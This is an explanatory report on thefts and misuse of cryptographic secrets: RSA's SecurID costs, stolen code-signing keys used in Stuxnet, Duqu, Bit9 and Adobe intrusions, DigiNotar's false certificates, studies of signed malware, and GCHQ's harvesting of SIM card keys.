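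### What it cost

EMC's *Form 10-Q* for the second quarter of 2011, its report to the US financial regulator, puts the cost to the company at $66.3 million. This was an accounting charge, a sum set aside for the fobs and monitoring that customers were expected to request, though some news coverage described it as money already spent. RSA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, fell to 34.6 percent from 69.1 percent a year earlier. Without the charge, it would have been about 68 percent.

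The $66.3 million leaves out the first quarter, when EMC also paid for the investigation, stronger defences and early help to customers. EMC did not report this spending separately, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals leaves first-quarter revenue of $174.3 million and direct costs of $80 million. At the previous year's first-quarter margin of 67.6 percent, those costs would have been about $56 million. The difference of about $24 million would bring the total to around $90 million. The estimate could be too high or too low, because the mix of products also affects the margin and EMC may have booked some of the response under other headings.

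The $66.3 million charge turned out to be too large. In October 2012, EMC expected to release part of the reserve, which would add $18 million to that year's net income (EMC's *Form 8-K* (2012)). The $18 million is an after-tax figure, so it can't be subtracted directly from the charge. The release suggests that fewer customers took up the offer than EMC had planned for, or that the work cost less. Even the original charge was modest for the scale of the offer, at about $5 per fob if spread over 13 million fobs with nothing left for monitoring.

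EMC's accounts also exclude what its customers spent. Lockheed had to cut off remote access and distribute tens of thousands of replacement tokens, the Defense Department had to do the same across its own networks, and thousands of smaller organisations had to decide whether to replace theirs. There is no reliable total for these costs.

Customers kept buying SecurID after the theft. RSA's revenue rose 13 percent in the second quarter, and EMC told investors that SecurID sales had grown too. Lockheed kept using it, and a European financial institution placed a new order worth more than $900,000. RSA's gross margin recovered to about 67 percent in the second half of the year. One likely reason customers stayed is that switching to a competitor would have required them to rebuild their login systems, and they would still have had to give every user a new device.

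## Signing keys stolen from Taiwanese hardware makers and used in Stuxnet and Duqu

More than a year before the break-in at RSA, somebody signed two components of the sabotage program Stuxnet with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Over the next five years, researchers found malware signed with the keys of three more Taiwanese hardware makers, JMicron, C-Media and Foxconn. How the attackers got these keys is not publicly known.

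### Why Windows demands signed drivers

A driver is a program that lets an operating system control hardware, such as a network card. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the system, where software can change almost anything, including what other programs see. A malicious driver can remove its own files from the file lists that Windows shows to users and antivirus programs. Researchers call software that hides this way a rootkit.

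eWeek's *Microsoft Hardens Vista Against Kernel-Mode Malware* describes Microsoft's response as a direct attempt to restrict rootkits. From Windows Vista onwards, 64-bit versions of Windows refused to load unsigned kernel software, even for a user with administrator privileges, according to Microsoft's *Digital Signatures for Kernel Modules on Systems Running Windows Vista* (2007). On 32-bit versions the signature was optional.

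When a driver loads, Windows checks that its digest matches the one its maker signed. The signed digest is usually in a separate catalogue file, but drivers that load at the start of the boot have an embedded signature. Windows then checks the certificates behind the signature. A commercial authority such as VeriSign has signed the maker's certificate, and Microsoft has signed a certificate for the authority's key, so the kernel needs to trust only Microsoft.

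As with any signed software, these checks do not show that the driver is harmless. Microsoft separately tested drivers and signed those that passed, but makers could skip this testing and sign with their own keys. A thief with one of those keys could therefore sign a rootkit that would pass all of these checks.

A bought certificate would not carry a major company's name, as the Slovak antivirus company ESET points out in *Why steal digital certificates* (2010). Security software often adds signed files automatically to its list of safe programs, according to *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2*, a blog post by the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's own list held 124 programs signed with JMicron's certificate, all of them clean (*Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4*).

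### Realtek and JMicron, 2010

Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks, looking for computers used to program Siemens industrial controllers. It then altered the controllers' instructions, apparently to sabotage uranium enrichment in Iran. The earliest sample that Symantec, a US security company, had found by February 2011 dated from June 2009 and had no signed drivers, according to its *Stuxnet Dossier*. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed two drivers with Realtek's key. One, mrxcls.sys, restarted Stuxnet whenever the computer booted. The other, mrxnet.sys, hid the files that Stuxnet had placed on USB drives.

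The first driver was already a year old by then. Chappell, in *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader*, suggests that the attackers may have had to wait for a stolen certificate before they could sign it. The unsigned version from June 2009 is consistent with this, though they could also have had the key earlier and chosen not to use it yet.

Stuxnet probably did not need the signature to load its drivers into the kernel. The programmers left a folder name, "objfre_w2k_x86", inside mrxnet.sys, which indicates that they built it for 32-bit Windows, where unsigned drivers could still load. Symantec says the attackers signed the drivers to avoid suspicion. On Vista, for example, an unsigned driver triggered a warning.

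VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, five days after Realtek's certificate expired. Realtek was notified of the theft on 24 June, according to ESET's main report on the case, *Stuxnet Under the Microscope*, by Matrosov, Rodionov and colleagues. VeriSign revoked the certificate with Realtek's consent (Softpedia's *New Stuxnet-Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*). Symantec dates the revocation to 16 July; Matrosov and colleagues date it to 17 July.

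Also on 17 July, ESET found a similar driver signed with a JMicron certificate, which VeriSign revoked on 22 July. The driver's file date was 14 July, before VeriSign revoked the Realtek certificate, which suggests it was not a response to that revocation. ESET could not tell whether the attackers had switched because the Realtek certificate was exposed or used different certificates for different attacks. They may also have switched because Realtek's certificate had expired and could not be used for new signatures, while JMicron's was valid until July 2012.

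Some news outlets reported a new version of Stuxnet, which went beyond the evidence. Kaspersky had detected the JMicron driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, and could not find the program that was supposed to install it.

ESET also considered whether the attackers had obtained a certificate by posing as JMicron. In *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568*, Goretsky (2010) reported that genuine JMicron drivers carried the same certificate, and concluded that it was stolen. The match rules out a certificate issued to an impostor, but the certificates would also match if an intruder had used JMicron's signing computer without copying the key.

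### Timestamps and the choice of a revocation date

Code-signing certificates expire after a few years, but people go on installing old drivers. To keep those drivers working, a maker can ask an independent time-stamping authority to certify when it signed each one. Kim, Kwon and colleagues explain in *The Broken Shield* (2018) that Windows then accepts the signature if the certificate was valid at that time. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that Windows displayed no warning when it installed Stuxnet's drivers, even though the Realtek certificate had expired. The time-stamping rule would explain the lack of a warning.

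Revocation also depends on dates. The authority that issued the certificate, working with the owner, sets an effective revocation date, which can lie in the past. Signatures with a timestamp before that date stay valid and later ones do not. An industry rule quoted in the CA/Browser Forum's *Invalidity Date*, a mailing-list discussion among certificate authorities and software makers, says the purpose is to limit the damage to sound software. For Realtek, the options would have looked like this:

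| Effective revocation date | Stuxnet drivers signed 25 January 2010 | Genuine drivers signed with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2010 | Still trusted | Still trusted |
| 24 January 2010 | Rejected | Rejected if signed after that date |
| Day the certificate was issued | Rejected | All rejected |

The middle option works only if the owner knows when the thief first used the key. Any undiscovered file the thief signed before 24 January would remain trusted. Kim and colleagues found 62 certificates with wrongly set dates, which left 402 malicious files with valid signatures. The last option is safe against the thief but worst for customers, whose sound cards and network adapters might stop working when they reinstall a driver.

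Kaspersky at first thought that recalling a certificate like Realtek's "simply isn't feasible", because so much of Realtek's software would become unusable. A contributor to the Cryptography mailing list gave the same warning and added that 64-bit Windows would block the affected drivers altogether.

VeriSign revoked the certificate, but both the legitimate and the malicious drivers kept working. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* said that Realtek and JMicron drivers would continue to run and that Stuxnet's would still load without a warning. It said revocation would only stop the attackers from signing anything more. Even that made little difference in Realtek's case, because the certificate had already expired.

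Kaspersky attributed this to "the way certificates work" and did not give the effective date VeriSign had chosen for the revocation. Either a late date or a failure to check the revocation list would explain the result. mrxcls.sys loaded early in the boot process, when the computer probably had no network connection to fetch the list. Either way, antivirus companies had to stop the drivers, and Kaspersky had already set its products to block the signature.

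### C-Media and Duqu, 2011

On 14 October 2011, a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics alerted Symantec to a program closely resembling Stuxnet. The laboratory called it Duqu. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* states that the program was built for espionage and contained no code for industrial controllers, but that its developers had access to Stuxnet's source code. Duqu's driver was almost identical to Stuxnet's mrxcls.sys and did the same job.

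Symantec recovered two versions of that driver, both compiled at the same second in November 2010. One, jminet7.sys, was unsigned and had a name resembling JMicron's. The other, cmi4432.sys, carried a valid signature from C-Media, an audio chip maker in Taipei. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere say in *W32.Duqu*, a shorter paper with the same title, that they believe the key was stolen from C-Media. The certificate was due to expire in August 2012, but VeriSign, its issuer, revoked it on the day Symantec received the sample.

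Three days later the attackers compiled two more drivers. Both were 24,960 bytes, the same size as the unsigned version, while the signed one was 29,568 bytes. The attackers had probably gone back to unsigned drivers, so the revocation may have deprived them of the C-Media signature, but it did not stop the operation.

### Foxconn and Duqu 2.0, 2015

In 2015 a Kaspersky engineer testing a new product on a company server noticed unusual network traffic. Investigators found a new version of Duqu on about two dozen of the company's machines (Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0*). The malware had also reached hotels and conference venues that hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

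Most of Duqu 2.0 existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart erased it. To get back in, the attackers installed a driver on a few servers that connected the company's network to the internet. According to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module*, the driver checked incoming traffic for a secret keyword, such as "romanian.antihacker". It then took traffic from the sender that looked like ordinary encrypted web browsing and passed it to the server's file-sharing or remote-desktop service.

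These servers ran 64-bit Windows, so the signature requirement did apply. The attackers had signed the driver on 19 February 2015 with a certificate issued to Hon Hai Precision Industry, better known as Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and devices for many other companies. The certificate was valid from August 2012 to August 2015, and Foxconn itself had used it in February 2013 to sign several drivers for Dell laptops.

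Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, was puzzled that the attackers had used a signed driver, because they already had zero-day exploits that could load unsigned code into the kernel. His explanation is that the driver would let them return even if Microsoft fixed those flaws and Kaspersky restarted every machine.

The driver's signature also helped to expose the attackers. Kaspersky's staff knew about the earlier cases and searched their systems for unusual certificates. Foxconn had used this one so rarely that it stood out immediately.

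### How the attackers might have obtained the keys

No one has confirmed any of the explanations below for any of the four firms. Some news reports describe a break-in at Foxconn as fact, but Kaspersky, which found the driver, said it had no confirmation that anyone had compromised any of these manufacturers.

Realtek and JMicron both have offices in the Hsinchu Science Park, which led ESET to suspect an inside job. Symantec suggested that someone might have physically entered both companies, but called this speculation. However, the park is the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, so it is not much of a coincidence that two chip firms have offices there. Proximity to the park also explains the later cases less well, since C-Media is based in Taipei and Foxconn's headquarters is about 40 miles from the park, although Foxconn has a branch there.

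Kaspersky's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* raised another possibility, that both firms had been infected with malware such as Zeus, a widespread criminal program that stole banking passwords and certificates. Its operators could then have sold the keys. ESET doubted this because it thought Zeus probably targeted the certificates of banking websites. Later research by Symantec weakens that objection. Over a month, Symantec collected almost 800 samples of malware, many of them Zeus, that could copy private keys from the store where Windows keeps them. All but one of the kinds it examined automatically took everything in the store as soon as the computer started. Such malware could therefore have taken a code-signing key from an infected office computer by accident, though the research doesn't show that this happened.

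F-Secure had considered that the Realtek key might have been stolen in a targeted intrusion into the company's source-code systems, like the Aurora attacks on Google and other firms. Kaspersky also came to favour hacking as the explanation. It had found no other malware signed with these certificates, which suggested that only one group had them, and it had seen the same attackers infect hardware manufacturers in the Asia-Pacific region in 2014 and 2015. The lack of other signed malware counts against a sale on the criminal market, where several buyers would probably have used the keys, but it is also consistent with theft by an insider or a burglar working for one government.

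Kaspersky also noticed that the attackers had not reused a certificate across campaigns. It feared that they had more, which would mean that the known cases are an undercount.

### Who was behind Stuxnet and Duqu

Packet Storm calls Stuxnet the likely work of American and Israeli teams, and says many researchers believe Israel alone made both versions of Duqu. The Wilson Quarterly's *Advanced malware is spying on the Iranian nuclear talks. It's probably Israel* also says Israel was probably behind Duqu 2.0. Neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

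Shared source code links Stuxnet to Duqu, but nothing in the code links either one nearly as firmly to a country. The targets suggest states worried about Iran's nuclear programme, but clues inside malware are easy to plant. Some people connected the word "myrtus", found in a Stuxnet driver, to the biblical Esther, but Symantec warned against reading too much into it. Raiu thought the Taiwanese certificates might have been meant to throw suspicion on China. Duqu 2.0 contained the keyword "ugly.gorilla", and a reader of Kaspersky's report pointed out that a hacker in Mandiant's exposé of APT1 used that name.

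### Microsoft takes over driver signing

In 2016, Microsoft stopped relying on manufacturers to guard these keys. New installations of Windows 10 version 1607, released that year, would not load new kernel drivers unless Microsoft had signed them (Microsoft (2016)). Older drivers signed with manufacturers' own keys still loaded, many of them for another decade.

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would end default trust in those too. Waxman (2026) says in *Advancing Windows driver security* that requiring makers to store their own private keys had led to abuse and credential theft. Microsoft used two years of records of which drivers people load to compile a list of reputable old ones that may still run, rather than choosing a cut-off date. This avoids much of the revocation dilemma, because the list can separate legitimate drivers from malicious ones signed with the same key.

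Microsoft still limits the new policy to avoid breaking legitimate software. Each Windows 11 computer first spends at least 100 hours and three restarts in an evaluation mode that blocks nothing. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the count returns to zero whenever the computer loads a driver that the policy would block. A computer that regularly uses an unlisted old driver will therefore never start enforcing the policy. A malicious driver signed years ago with a stolen key could likewise keep the protection off by continuing to load.

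## Bit9, Adobe and later thefts of code-signing keys

None of the four Taiwanese firms has explained how attackers were able to sign malware in its name. Two American software companies, Bit9 and Adobe, disclosed much more after intruders signed malware in their names in July 2012. Bit9 had left its key on an ordinary virtual machine, while Adobe kept its in a hardware security module (HSM).

### Why Bit9's key defeated Bit9's product

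Bit9, a security company in Waltham, Massachusetts, sold whitelisting software. Each customer drew up a list of approved software, and a Bit9 program on every computer tried to block everything else. Antivirus software, by contrast, blocks only the files it recognises as malicious. KrebsOnSecurity (2013), the news site that broke the story, reported that Bit9's clients included the US government and at least 30 of the Fortune 100 companies.

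Whitelisting works well against new malware because no customer has approved it. But Bit9's product also accepted files signed by trusted publishers, and Bit9 was trusted by default, probably so that its own updates would install without trouble. A protected computer would therefore run anything signed with Bit9's key. One reader of the site objected that Bit9 already ran an online database of known files and could have added each update to it.

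A key like Realtek's made malware look respectable. On the computers of Bit9's customers, Bit9's key amounted to permission to run.

### The break-in at Bit9

The intruders entered through a public web server in July 2012 using SQL injection, typing database commands into a web page that passed them on unchecked. They planted a backdoor called HiKit and took over two legitimate user accounts, which gave them access to a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server) that held a signing key.

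According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013), an employee had started up that machine in July. It held an old certificate, valid until May 2013, that Bit9 had not used since January but had not revoked. The machine also lacked Bit9's own whitelisting software, which the company called an "operational oversight". In *Hidden Lynx*, a report for Symantec, Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues (2013) say that the web server was the unprotected machine. Both accounts may be right, since Bit9 referred to "a handful of computers" in its first statement.

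The intruders signed 32 malicious files by Symantec's count, or "some 33" by KrebsOnSecurity's. It is unclear whether they copied the key. KrebsOnSecurity found two of the files, signed on 13 and 25 July, and Bit9 shut the virtual machine down late that month. With a copy, they could have kept signing files through the autumn. The two dates are consistent with the intruders using the key on Bit9's system without copying it, but two dates out of 32 are weak evidence.

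The machine stayed off until January 2013. In a blog post quoted in Dark Reading's *Bit9's Delicate Disclosure Dance A Sign Of The Times*, Bit9 said this was why it had not noticed the intrusion. That is only part of the explanation, because the signed malware was by then running on customers' computers. Bit9 learned of the breach on 29 January from an outside party that was not a customer. It then revoked the certificate, contacted all its customers and gave antivirus companies the hashes of the signed files.

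### The three customers and Hidden Lynx

Bit9 said the intruders had attacked three of its customers, which it did not name. Its chief technology officer, Harry Sverdlove, told KrebsOnSecurity that "it was a campaign using us" and that the attackers had targeted Bit9 because they could not reach its customers directly.

Symantec's timeline supports this. Since late June, the group had been infecting visitors to ten legitimate websites that its targets were likely to use, in a campaign known as VOHO. Nearly 4,000 machines downloaded its malware. The infections relied on a flaw in Internet Explorer and stopped after Microsoft fixed it on 10 July. By 13 July the group had a Bit9-signed copy of Naid, the remote-control program it kept for its most valuable targets. On 16 July it began infecting visitors to the websites again, through a flaw in Java, and over the next three days it broke into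 three organisations that used Bit9.

Symantec states as fact that Bit9's product had stopped the group earlier, both in the report and in *Hidden Lynx*, a short summary with the same title, but the timeline does not prove this. Doherty and colleagues write only that the group "may" have learned during the first phase that its targets used Bit9.

The identities of the three customers are also uncertain. Bit9 said they were neither government bodies nor critical infrastructure, but Symantec found some of the signed files at US defence companies, which the US government classes as critical infrastructure. Either Bit9 was using the term loosely, or some of the files had spread beyond its three customers.

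Symantec attributed the intrusion to a group it named Hidden Lynx. A Symantec researcher told Insurance Journal (2013) that the company placed the group in China because much of the attack infrastructure was there and the malware's authors had used Chinese tools and code. Naid had also appeared in the Aurora attacks of 2009.

The link to the Chinese state is weaker. Symantec thought Hidden Lynx was probably a business of 50 to 100 people who stole information for clients. Its attacks on defence contractors suggested that some of those clients were states, but The World (2016) reported that Symantec knew of no connection with the Chinese government.

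Other security companies may have had similar losses. Jaime Blasco, a researcher at the security firm AlienVault, told Dark Reading that intruders had broken into three or four larger security companies in the previous year and that none had disclosed it. He did not name the companies or say what the intruders took.

### How intruders used Adobe's key without taking it

In September 2012 Adobe announced that someone had signed malicious files with its code-signing certificate. Adobe had received samples of two malicious tools from a single source. One extracted password hashes from Windows, and the other was an add-on for Microsoft's web server software. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) dates the signatures to 25 and 26 July.

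The private key was in an HSM in a physically secure facility. Adobe's build servers, which turn source code into finished programs, could send files to a signing service. The intruders broke into another Adobe machine and from there reached a build server. The HSM could not distinguish their signing requests from legitimate ones because the requests came "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", as Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, put it in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Adobe Signing Certificate Hijacked, Company Will Revoke* (2012).

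SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware* reports that a spokesperson answered "Definitely not!" when asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates. Adobe's investigation had confirmed that the key never left the hardware security module (HSM). The weak point was the build server, which was not configured to Adobe's own standards. According to Computerwoche, Arkin said that the company was investigating why its procedure for granting access to the signing service had not detected the misconfiguration.

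Adobe could recover more cleanly than Realtek. It shut down the signing service, so the intruders could no longer sign files. On 4 October it had the certificate revoked for everything signed after 10 July, a date about two weeks before the first known malicious signature. Software signed earlier remained valid, and Adobe reissued the newer programs under a new certificate. In the meantime, a person working offline checked each file before it was signed.

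Adobe waited a week after the announcement to revoke the certificate so that customers had time to prepare. It also warned administrators that adding the certificate to Windows' untrusted list did not appear to stop the two tools from running.

No government or company has officially named a state as responsible. Arkin spoke of "advanced persistent threat" tactics, a term often applied to state-backed groups, but did not say who had used them. In *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?*, Paganini (2012) considered it highly probable that state-sponsored hackers were responsible, but presented this as a personal belief and offered no evidence from the intrusion.

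### DigiNotar's false certificates

A year earlier, an intruder had misused HSMs with far worse results at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities are the firms whose signatures browsers rely on to confirm that a website is genuine. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in and found that the intruder had taken control of all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates and had issued at least 531 false ones in July 2011, including 26 that covered any Google address (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012, *Black Tulip*). The intruder could issue them only while the keys in the HSMs were active, and staff activated those keys with smartcards. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had done so, but some servers automatically signed new lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key, so at least some of the keys were also available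 to the intruder.

DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, revoked those it knew of and believed it had contained the problem. But the intruder issued another 124 the next day, and somebody used one of the Google certificates for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. The interception was discovered on 28 August because the Chrome browser made an extra check on Google's own certificates and warned a Gmail user. The HSMs had kept no useful logs, and the intruder controlled the servers that held the other logs, so nobody could say what else the keys had signed. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

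Several traces led Hoogstraaten and colleagues to an intruder in Iran. The intruder had once connected for a few seconds without hiding their address, which belonged to an Iranian broadband customer. Whether the Iranian state was involved is disputed. CCDCOE's case entry *DigiNotar (2011)* records that the hacker described the attack as revenge on the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. Revenge does not explain spying on hundreds of thousands of people in Iran, which would interest the Iranian authorities much more. But Fox-IT thought the attacker had probably redirected the traffic by feeding false addresses to internet providers' servers, which an outsider could do without the providers' help.

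The HSMs at Adobe and DigiNotar worked as promised, and there is no sign that anyone copied a key from either. Adobe still had to withdraw almost three months of signatures, and DigiNotar went out of business. An HSM also gives no protection once it has signed something that is itself a credential, such as a certificate. The certificate used to intercept Google traffic kept working after the intruder had left DigiNotar's network.

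### BlackTech and the D-Link certificate

In July 2018, ESET (2018) reported malware signed with a valid certificate from D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of network equipment. D-Link had used the same certificate to sign its own software, so ESET concluded that it was probably stolen. The malware consisted of a backdoor called Plead and a tool that collected passwords saved in browsers and Outlook. The security company Trend Micro had already tied Plead to BlackTech, an espionage group that mainly targets Taiwan.

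D-Link revoked two certificates on 3 July. Security Affairs' *BlackTech APT using stolen D-Link certificates to spread malware* quotes a statement in which D-Link said that the same group had attacked several other companies in Asia. ESET did not link BlackTech to any state, but US and Japanese government agencies linked it to China in 2023.

BlackTech also used a certificate from Changing Information Technology, a Taiwanese security company. The certificate was revoked on 4 July 2017, but BlackTech was still signing tools with it a year later. Mustang Panda has used revoked certificates in the same way.

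By then the use of stolen certificates was no longer confined to a few elite groups. Virus Bulletin's *Malware authors' continued use of stolen certificates isn't all bad news* (2018) cites Symantec's 2016 description of a campaign that used nine stolen certificates, as well as IBM's 2015 research on criminals who sold code signing as a service. A signature made with a stolen certificate is therefore poor evidence by itself that a state is involved.

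### How much malware carries a stolen signature

*Certified Malware*, a 2017 paper by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras of the University of Maryland, made the first systematic count of signed malware. It examined more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 collection, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Of these, 325 were signed, 189 of them validly, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*.

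A far larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, was presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. It combined a public malware collection with a security company's files and kept the signed Windows programs that at least three antivirus engines had flagged. This left 3,216,113 files and 43,286 certificates. About 1.9 million of the files were merely unwanted, such as programs that display advertisements, and the rest were malware.

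The researchers then worked out how each signature had been obtained. Microsoft's checking tool identified signatures that did not match their files and certificates from authorities that Windows does not trust. For the rest, they relied on the reasons authorities published for revoking certificates. They took "key compromise" to mean a stolen key and "privilege withdrawn" to mean that somebody had deceived the authority. In cases of deception, they checked a database of registered companies to see whether the name belonged to a real firm. They applied the same label to other certificates with the same public key or a very similar name.

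| How the signer got the signature | Certificates | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or malformed signature, not valid | 20,672 | 1,287,115 |
| Certificate from an untrusted authority | 8,259 | 15,035 |
| Stolen key, or use of the owner's signing machine | 284 | 21,991 |
| Trusted certificate obtained in a real firm's name | 193 | 3,070 |
| Trusted certificate obtained in an invented firm's name | 125 | 1,480 |
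| Trusted certificate, method unknown | 22,650 | 1,887,730 |

(Some certificates and files appear in more than one row.)

Almost half of the 43,286 certificates appear with signatures that fail Windows' check. Anyone can produce such a signature by pasting one from another program, so the total is not a count of stolen keys. Among the 602 trusted certificates whose origin the researchers could establish, just under half involved a stolen key or a misused signing machine. That share cannot be applied to the other 22,650, because certificate authorities give reasons for only a minority of revocations, mostly recent ones. The study also groups cases like Adobe's with thefts of the key itself.

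The paper found that malware signed with stolen keys took an average of 66 days to reach VirusTotal, a public scanning service, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates obtained in a real firm's name and 39 days for malware signed with certificates in an invented firm's name. After the theft, 78 percent of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software, which suggests that most owners had not noticed.

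Certificate authorities had revoked only 2,072 of the 11,797 trusted certificates used on malware, or about 18 percent. In the 2017 study's much smaller sample, they had revoked 27 of 111, or 24 percent. One certificate issued in 2013 had signed 2,089 pieces of malware and was still not revoked. Some authorities can no longer publish revocations because the certificates they need to sign their revocation lists have expired. When Zhao and colleagues ran Microsoft's tool, 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files signed with trusted certificates still passed.

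These figures provide little information about states. The study does not try to identify the signers, many of whom were surely ordinary criminals. It also excludes files that fewer than three antivirus engines recognised, and a careful espionage group is more likely than a criminal gang to produce such files.

### Rules on storing code-signing keys

Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, whose members include certificate authorities and software makers, has required any firm that obtains a publicly trusted code-signing certificate to keep the private key in certified hardware, such as an HSM or a secure USB device. Many firms could previously keep it in an ordinary file. In March 2026 the Forum cut the maximum life of a new certificate from 39 months to 460 days. Any certificate issued under the old storage rule should have expired by the end of August 2026.

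The hardware rule would have made it much harder to copy a key from a machine like Bit9's, but it would not have helped Adobe, which already met that standard in 2012. The 2026 study does not show whether the rule works, because its files go up only to October 2024, when many certificates issued under the old rule were still valid.

### Two incidents reported in late 2026

Intruders still target the systems that request signatures. In November 2026 Kaspersky described a months-long intrusion at an unnamed Russian software developer, in which a group called BO Team gained control of the firm's code-signing server and build system. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) says analysts consider the group Ukrainian but reports no tie to the Ukrainian government. Kaspersky thought the intruders were probably preparing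 to attack the developer's customers, though nobody has confirmed a malicious release.

On 5 December, somebody used two automated accounts belonging to HashiCorp, an American software company, to add secret-stealing code to 12 of its projects. One was Vault, a program that other organisations use to store passwords and keys. Two days later, the security company Aikido published *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, which found that credentials had leaked from at least six of the projects. The leaked credentials appeared to include both release keys and the login details for HashiCorp's signing service, so changing the login details alone would not be enough. Aikido had found no malicious release, and no link to a state is known.

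## SIM card keys and the reported operation against Gemalto

Every SIM card holds a secret key, and the phone company that issued the card holds a copy. In February 2015 the American news site The Intercept (2015) reported that British and American spies had stolen these keys in bulk and had broken into Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. The report relied on the spies' own files, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. These files identify the intruders, whereas investigators in the earlier cases had to work out who the intruders were from the traces they left. The files don't show how much the spies took from Gemalto.

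### What a copy of a SIM key allows

The card's manufacturer writes the key, called a Ki, into the chip and sends the phone company a copy. Like the seed in a fob, the Ki is a shared secret, and it stays the same for as long as the card is in use.

When a phone connects to a 2G network, the network sends it a random number, and the SIM card uses its secret key, Ki, to calculate the answer that proves its identity. The card also uses Ki and the random number to calculate a temporary key, which the phone and the network use to encrypt the call. The temporary key is never sent over the air, because each side can calculate it.

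This encryption protects the call only between the phone and the mast. The phone company can listen beyond that point, and its own government can order it to help. A foreign government would have to ask for permission, break into the network or attack the phone.

The random number travels unencrypted, so anyone with an antenna nearby can record it along with the scrambled call. A spy who obtains the Ki, even years later, can repeat the card's calculation, recover the temporary key and play the call without telling a court or phone company. The antenna only receives, so it leaves no trace on the network, whereas a spy who forces a phone onto a fake mast has to transmit, and another country's security service may notice. Christopher Soghoian, then the chief technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that stolen keys were "like a time machine", because agencies could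 go back to recorded calls by people they had not suspected at the time.

A technique called forward secrecy prevents this. For each conversation, the two sides agree on a new key that nobody can reconstruct from the permanent key, and they discard the new key afterward. Mobile networks did not use forward secrecy in 2015. It requires public-key cryptography, which takes more computing power and memory than a shared secret, as Sophos' *How the Great SIM Heist could have been avoided* (2015) points out. SIM cards were also meant mainly to prevent billing fraud.

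A single Ki exposes only one customer's calls, but the file that accompanies a delivery of new cards is much closer to a master secret because it lists the key of every card in the batch. In 2011 Gemalto sent 450,000 cards from Mexico to Deutsche Telekom in one shipment. At 16 bytes each, their keys would take up about 7 megabytes, which is small enough to email.

### How GCHQ collected keys

*PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), a top-secret report by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes how SIM makers and phone companies often exchanged SIM card keys by email or file transfer. They used encryption that GCHQ could break, or occasionally none. GCHQ's analysts already searched its store of intercepted messages for these files by hand, and the report describes a test of a way to automate the work.

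The program retrieved messages containing "Ki" near "IMSI", the number that identifies a card to the network. It then picked out the lines that seemed to contain both a key and an IMSI. Because the companies listed each key beside its IMSI, GCHQ, unlike a thief with unlabelled SecurID seeds, did not have to work out whose key it was.

The program's search was fairly crude. In a two-week comparison, analysts looking for keys from one Afghan phone company found 14 messages, while the program, searching for any company's keys, found 12. Only three messages were on both lists. The program missed messages that lacked the term "IMSI" or had the two numbers on separate lines.

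According to The Intercept, GCHQ also used an NSA search system to read the email of engineers and other staff at SIM makers and phone companies, and obtained the Facebook passwords of Gemalto employees. GCHQ ranked 154 email addresses by how often they appeared in messages containing keys, partly to find new targets. The top address belonged to someone at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

Some of these messages were not about deliveries. GCHQ's *CCNE Email Harvesting January 10 March 10 Trial*, a slide from the same project, shows two people trying to find out why sample cards will not log in. One asks the other for the decrypted value of a Ki. Encrypting the original file did not protect its contents once staff discussed them in ordinary email.

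GCHQ wrote that it could often use a small number of Kis to generate much larger batches. It did not explain how, but this suggests that some keys were not random and that GCHQ had worked out the rule used to generate them. *The RSA SecurID Problem* had raised a similar worry, that manufacturers might calculate every fob's seed from one secret.

### How many keys

Estimates of the number of keys stolen vary widely. *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, published by the security writer Bruce Schneier the day after the article appeared, described the theft of keys for billions of phones. The Intercept wrote that the agencies had collected millions of keys in three months of 2010. The Register (2015), a technology news site, put the number in GCHQ's trial at just over 106,000.

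The smallest figure has the clearest basis. GCHQ ran its program on six two-week periods between December 2009 and March 2010. About four-fifths of the keys (84,874) came from one Somali phone company that GCHQ was not interested in, though it passed them to the NSA. All the other networks together yielded fewer than 22,000. A slide in GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial* gives 300,000 for a Somali provider, a number that The Intercept describes as the total by June.

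The "millions" may come from a chart in GCHQ's report. The chart covers every key GCHQ's teams acquired in the first quarter of 2010, and its scale runs to ten million. But GCHQ noted that many of the larger batches came from unnamed partners, and it did not expect automated interception to match those batches or the ones it generated itself. The agencies may well have acquired millions of keys, but the report does not show that they took most of them from messages between companies. There is no published basis for "billions".

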